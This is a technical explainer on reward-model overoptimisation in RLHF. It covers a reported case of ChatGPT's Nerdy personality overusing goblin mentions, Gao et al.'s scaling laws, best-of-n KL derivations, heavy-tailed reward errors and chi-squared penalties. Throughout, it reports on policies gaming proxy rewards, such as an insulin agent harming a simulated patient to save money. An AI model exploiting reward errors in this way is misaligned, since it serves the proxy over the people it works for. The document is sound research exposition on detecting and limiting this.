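At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which accounts for some of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy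 style tended to score the responses with creatures higher, so mentioning creatures had become an easy way to earn credit for playfulness.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's responses become training examples, and those examples strengthen the habit even where it isn't rewarded.

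OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same behaviour. OpenAI therefore added an instruction in Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

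## How true quality rises and falls as the proxy is optimised

OpenAI discovered the fault in its GPT-4o update only after release, and did not report in its account when quality began to fall during training. Finding that point means measuring true quality repeatedly during optimisation, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided collecting these judgements by using a large reward model in place of people.

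### A reward model instead of raters

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. After holding back 10% of the pairs for validation, they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n sampling, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model throughout optimisation. They set the initial policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

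Averaged over many prompts, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a 12-million-parameter proxy was the correct answer, "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was an explanation of potholes, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the correct answer on both.

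### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It changes no weights, but it still defines a new distribution over responses, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the original policy. Let $u$ be the share of the original policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

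$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.19 nats with two samples and 5.9 nats with 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so moving far from the original policy takes a great deal of computation.

The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among its n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

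### The fitted curves and their peaks

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and between proxies. In both formulas, $a$ determines the early gains and $b$ determines how quickly they shrink.

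The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats, or about 147 samples:

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

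The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain. In this example, 16 samples achieve 90% of the largest possible gain with about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the peak. The gain would return to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero at

$$d = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)$$

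and the gain there is $b\,d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.72$, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. Because $a/b$ is in an exponent, a slightly more robust reward model permits much more optimisation. For the same reason, a small error in estimating the constants can badly misplace the peak.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. The team chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. The team kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, although these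 scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern in best-of-n sampling, where the standard method improves and then deteriorates as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible shapes for the true reward as selection strengthens: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

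### Why early gains follow the square root

Suppose an optimiser multiplies each response's probability by $e^{tr}$ and rescales, as the optimal policy under a KL penalty does with $t = 1/\beta$. When $t$ is small, the KL divergence is about $t^2\sigma_r^2/2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Average quality $q$ rises by about $t\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$. The divergence therefore grows with the square of $t$ while the gain grows with $t$ itself, and eliminating $t$ gives

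$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_q \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and proxy reward on the initial policy's responses, and $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality. If $\sigma_q$ is 1, a perfect proxy has an initial coefficient of 1.41, and the value $a = 1$ in the example above corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, extend the approximation to $A\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with $B$ in place of $-b$. The second term depends on whether the highest-scoring responses are better or worse than expected from the overall correlation.

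They tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, with one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' average as the truth. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items, then predicted how the average human rating of the remaining items would change as they gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. Including $B$ reduced the prediction error by 34% for summaries, 26% for translations and 6% for stories, though the last improvement was within the margin of error. Human ratings make this stronger evidence than scores from a gold reward model. But the test went no further than 0.10 nats, which best-of-n usually exceeds with only two samples, so it supports the formula only at the very start of the curve, well before any peak.

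### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a later peak. With best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that both constants, $a$ and $b$, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, they could use the same $a$ for every proxy, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore helped PPO mainly by delaying the decline.

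More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. Larger proxies did not need substantially less data than smaller ones to pass the threshold, but this result may be peculiar to the experiment, since it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

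The team also suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data, but found only weak evidence for this. Newer results suggest otherwise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters provided the rewards, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge measured quality. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct-answer judge reached the higher gold rating.

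That reversal may partly reflect the choice of gold judge, which also answers directly and may share preferences with the smaller direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues used another model to compare some of the stories, the policies trained by direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The benefit of a larger judge was clearer, as a 14-billion-parameter direct judge gave the best results of any size tested for a 4-billion-parameter policy. A reward model can therefore usefully be larger than the policy it trains.

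Evidence on whether the policy's size affects overoptimisation is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. When Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of a run of about 460 steps. These findings could both be right, because training steps and KL divergence are different measures. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish that size has no effect.

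### Reinforcement learning spends more divergence

PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n only selects from the initial policy's outputs, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step builds on the one before, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Changes of wording that affect neither score still increase the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n requires choosing among 60,000 responses, which is extreme selection, but reaching it with PPO is much less demanding. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked far more alike, although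 PPO began with a larger gap between the scores and eventually reached a higher gold peak.

Direct training on preference pairs can also be inefficient. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and estimated its gain in quality by reweighting a fixed set of responses, which they scored with a separate reward model. At an average divergence of 0.04 nats, the gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved.

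### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their experiments, but in one they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with penalties of various strengths. Every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence. A developer could have obtained the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence.

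The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence from the reference model. Theory predicts this because the optimal policy under such a penalty has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

The team had some evidence that the result was sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the initial policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the team could not explain why.

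More recent experiments suggest that the kind of penalty matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that weakening the penalty over time worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy worked better still.

A penalty can also stop a policy from moving further from the reference model while its quality is still rising. Raychev and colleagues varied β, the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty, in an online form of DPO. They measured quality in Elo points, a rating based on wins in pairwise comparisons. The peak gold rating was 357 with β at 0.1 and 1,122 with β at 0.002, the weakest setting they tried. Even at that setting, the policy had moved less than 1 nat from the reference model by their smoothed estimate, so these runs give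 little evidence about what happens after much more drift.

### What fresh labels could add

Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's current responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each round contributes the gain for a distance of $d/k$:

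$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The benefit of relabelling is the last term, $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 2.72$, one round gives a gain of 1.36, two give 2.30 and four give 3.24. Each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount, but only until the rounds become too short for the formula to apply. Relabelling also does not reduce the losses already included in $a$, such as those from selecting on noise.

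Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added labels for responses to 1,000 prompts. The most reliable procedure trained each new reward model on the labels from every round so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model. With this procedure, the gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each round, though only slightly after the third. Gold scores turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats in the first round, but in the fourth they stayed positive even at high divergence.

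Gao and colleagues made their prediction for a policy that continues from where the previous round ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained policies this way, they became overoptimised in the early rounds and did not recover, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This suggests that developers who continue from the latest policy should collect new labels before quality falls, since a better reward model may not repair the damage afterwards. The result does not directly refute the formula, because each round was a full training run of 6,000 steps rather than a short part of a fixed total distance.

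### What a gold reward model leaves out

These experiments treat the gold model's labels as the truth, so they measure only the proxy's error in predicting those labels. Gao and colleagues stress that their setup cannot detect overoptimisation caused by labels that fail to reflect what people want. They also note that reward models correlate with one another. A proxy may share some of the gold model's mistakes, and optimisation that exploits those mistakes raises both scores, so the measured decline could come later than the real one. Their results come from a single set of prompts, although they saw visually similar curves in WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with web search.

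Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a check with human labels from Anthropic's 2022 work on training assistants. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The growing gap therefore also appears when people supply the labels. The second reward model would still miss any bias common to both halves of the data.

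### How the best achievable gain grows with the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found clean trends for reward model size but not for the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address that gap by asking how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons with a KL budget of $K$, and how a developer should set $K$ once $M$ is known.

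In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses admissible as answers, and someone has chosen the $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the prompt or the rewards. The gain over a base policy that ignores rewards then satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

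The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a policy close to the base policy cannot depend much on the rewards. A standard inequality limits its gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and this bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible. The data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons, so even a policy with an unlimited budget can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

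A policy can come close to this limit. If the comparisons cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, they determine the complete ranking of those responses, and the policy can choose the best admissible one. With noisy labels, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives nearly the same order once there are enough comparisons. For a fixed $p$ and very large $M$ and $K$, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

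The logarithm implies steeply diminishing returns. If $p$ is 1% and the budget is ample, the bound is 3.6 standard deviations with 30,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000. Ten times as much data raises the bound by only 17%.

Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the bound levels off but does not fall. The proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the data, so optimising it further brings no benefit but does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must come from the kind of errors real reward models make on responses they have little information about.

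Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so any benefit could come from more comparisons, more varied prompts or both. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each of ten values of $M$, they recorded the highest average gold gain over all values of n. In other runs, they replaced best-of-n with reweighting by $e^{tr}$, or added noise that changed a third of the labels.

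They fitted several functions of $M$ to these peak gains. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each fit accounts for, in four of their ten settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
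| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but are much less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests did not distinguish the two, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The two functions are almost linearly related over this range of $M$, so even an excellent fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ is only modest evidence for it over $\log M$.

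Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget would forgo possible gains, and a larger one would risk overoptimisation. For best-of-n, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so if the budget rises by as much as $\log(pM)$ does, a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can also double $n$. The rule is more useful for deciding how the budget should grow than for fixing its size, because $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 12.6 nats if $p$ is 1 and 5.7 nats if $p$ is one in a thousand.

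The experiments do not test the advice. For each amount of data, the team used the gold model to find the best n, which a developer without a gold model cannot do, and then analysed the peak's height but not its location. The team also selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, and all its labels came from a reward model. PPO requires far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that suits selection could be much too tight for reinforcement learning.

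## When a KL limit protects against reward errors, and what can replace it

A policy can stay very close to the reference model and still exploit its reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit's protection depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. If such errors are common enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no change in true quality.

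### Light and heavy tails

As before, let the proxy reward $r$ of a response be its true quality $q$ plus an error. The tail of a distribution, $\bar F(t)$, is the probability that a draw from it exceeds $t$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \exp(st)\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. A draw from a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, lands more than 10 standard deviations above the mean about 8 times in $10^{24}$. A draw from the heavy-tailed distribution with $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$ exceeds 10 once in a thousand times. Financial returns typically have heavy tails.

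A real language model writes responses of limited length, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorems still matter if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues construct the harmful policy directly. Choose a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. The policy raises the total probability of all responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$ and slightly lowers the probability of the rest, without changing the proportions within either group. Each response in the favoured group scores more than $t$, so the group adds at least $c$ to the average reward. For large $t$, the divergence is approximately

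$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so dividing by $t$ takes the whole expression to zero. Suppose that $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$, that $c = 10$, and that scores above the threshold come from errors on responses of ordinary quality:

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference model | Probability, new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
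|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The proxy gain stays at 15 points while the divergence falls by a factor of about 500. A larger $c$ would make the gain as large as desired. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model in all but one response in 100,000, and that response is no better than usual. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, moving to a threshold of 1,000 in the same way would take about 5,000 nats.

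The construction works for language models as well as for lists of scores because the reward depends only on the finished text. A model that chooses one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over finished responses, including the constructed one, with the same total divergence. A second theorem shows that if true quality is light-tailed, average quality stays close to the reference model's as the policy's divergence approaches zero. The gain in proxy reward must therefore come from the reward errors.

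Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find these policies. With a KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence may grow, and quality could rise with them. Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about a fixed KL target like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once a policy produces a few hugely overrated responses, increasing the errors on them can raise its reward more than improving its ordinary responses would, and larger errors need not increase the divergence.

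One remedy is to bound the reward. If no response can score more than 20, a group with 1% of the probability adds at most 0.2 points to the average. Bounding the reward does harm when extreme rewards are accurate. For example, if a trading agent's reward is capped at a fixed profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to avoid losses beyond the limit, including bankruptcy.

### Why light-tailed, independent errors are safer

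The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Because the reward $r$ is the sum of quality and error, this multiplier is the product of a quality factor and an error factor. If quality and error are independent under the reference model, each factor changes only the distribution of its own variable, so favouring large errors does not reduce the preference for quality.

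Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, each with variance 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1, at a KL divergence of 1 nat. At β = 0.5, it raises each by 2, at 4 nats. However weak the penalty becomes, half of the proxy gain is a real improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

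The same contrast appears when the KL limit is replaced by a filter that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold returns average quality to the reference model's level if the errors are heavy-tailed, but raises average quality without limit if they are light-tailed. Best-of-n sampling selects high scores in a similar way, so large errors are a danger there too.

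### Tests of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because post-training starts from a model that writes sensible text.

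Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored only 2.24, and its log-likelihood under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. Best-of-n sampling would gain far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it cannot rule out much larger errors on other sequences.

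Light-tailed reward errors that are independent of response quality could not have caused the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that quality and error are dependent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

Kwa and colleagues show with an example that an error averaging zero at every level of quality is not enough. Let quality be normal with variance 1. Mediocre responses, with quality between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. A response can score 10 by having a quality of 10, which happens less than once in $10^{23}$ draws, or by being mediocre with an error of at least 9, and errors that large occur in about three in a million mediocre responses. Strict selection therefore picks mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality of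 these responses as 0. It should be 1, since a response at the top of the mediocre range needs the smallest error, but in either case average quality does not keep improving as selection becomes stricter.

### Why chi-squared divergence penalises rare responses more

A different measure of divergence can make the harmful policy in the table expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

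KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Suppose training raises one response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales the others down to make room. The ratio for this response is 10,000. The response contributes 0.01 × log 10,000, or 0.092 nats, to the KL divergence, and the small reduction in the other responses brings the total down to 0.082. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.01 × 10,000, or 100.

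With a coefficient of 1 on the divergence, the change would increase reward minus penalty under a KL penalty if the response scored more than about 8 points above average. Under a chi-squared penalty, the response would have to score about 10,000 points above average. Similarly, from the first row of the table to the last, the policies' KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while their chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million.

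### What a correlated proxy can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* turns this stricter measure into a lower bound on true improvement. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy reward and quality on the reference model's responses, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$ be their standard deviations. Writing $J$ for average quality and $\hat J$ for average proxy reward, the bound for a single-response task is

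$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

To prove this, we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, then subtract $\rho$ times the quality from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The remainder can therefore contribute only a limited amount to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from quality.

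With $\rho = 0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. With $\rho = 0.5$, it guarantees only 0.07. For the response that rose from one in a million to 1%, the subtracted term at $\rho = 0.8$ is 6 standard deviations, so the response would have to score about 600 standard deviations above average before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

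The bound holds even if quality and error are dependent, but it requires finite variances and a policy that never writes anything the reference model could not write. Calculating the bound also requires $\rho$, which a developer can estimate only from trustworthy quality scores on a sample of responses. The bound can also be too cautious. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

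One experiment compared chi-squared and KL penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, which is better evidence for the chi-squared penalty than its slightly higher median.

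For agents that act over many steps, the choice of which behaviour to penalise mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, with each choice looking normal, and still leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in individual actions failed to improve on the reference policy's health score of about −73,000. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each situation and acted in it raised the score to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared. This second penalty requires an extra network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate the ratio between these frequencies for the two policies. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in ordinary single-response training, but Laidlaw et al. expect them to differ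 for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Chi-squared penalties are also hard to estimate for long responses. If a policy's log-ratio averages 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens, the KL contribution is 50 nats, but the probability ratio is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. A few sampled responses can then dominate the estimate.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Let $z$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO treats $\beta\log z$ as the reward that the policy implies for the response and fits these implied rewards to the preference labels. Huang and colleagues replace the logarithm with

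$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and clip the difference in implied reward between the two responses of a pair. This small change corresponds to penalising the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence as defined above. The KL part is there for a technical reason. A pure chi-squared penalty can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the step that converts rewards into probabilities.

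In the earlier example of an overrated response recommending a non-existent drug, the optimal policy at β = 1 recommends the drug 96% of the time under a KL penalty and 0.9% of the time under the combined penalty. The rate falls because a response's multiplier under the combined penalty grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. The combined penalty limits a correct solution that the reference model finds once in 1,000 attempts in the same way. Adding a chi-squared penalty therefore makes sense if a high score on a rare response is probably a mistake, which is unlikely when a reliable check produced the score.

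Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, their method compares well with any policy $\pi^\star$ that the data cover adequately:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ the number of pairs, $R$ the upper limit of the true reward (the lower limit is 0), $V$ a limit on differences in implied reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. The bound depends on coverage only for the policy one hopes to match, so poor coverage of other policies does not weaken the guarantee. For DPO, the paper constructs a case in which every choice of β either lets a false score influence the policy too much or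 keeps the policy too close to the reference model.

The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the candidate policies include the ideal one. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 5, so a developer cannot use the formula to decide how many labels to buy. The guarantee also covers only the error from having too few labels. If raters consistently reward flattery, the theorem's "true" reward includes flattery. Huang and colleagues prove that no method working from fixed data can have a guarantee of this kind for preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

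They tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging its summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings the two methods are indistinguishable, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The chi-squared method does better when β is too small or training goes on too long, because it avoids the collapse that DPO suffers under those conditions. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, since the same β restrains the policy more under the chi-squared method. Even so, tolerance of a badly chosen β is useful to a developer who can do only a few trial runs. The paper calls these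 evaluations preliminary, and results from one small model on one task are little evidence about large models.

### Resetting the reference model

Chi-squared penalties hold the policy closer to the reference model. Reference resets let it move further from the original reference model by periodically replacing that frozen model with a copy of the current policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines why these resets work.

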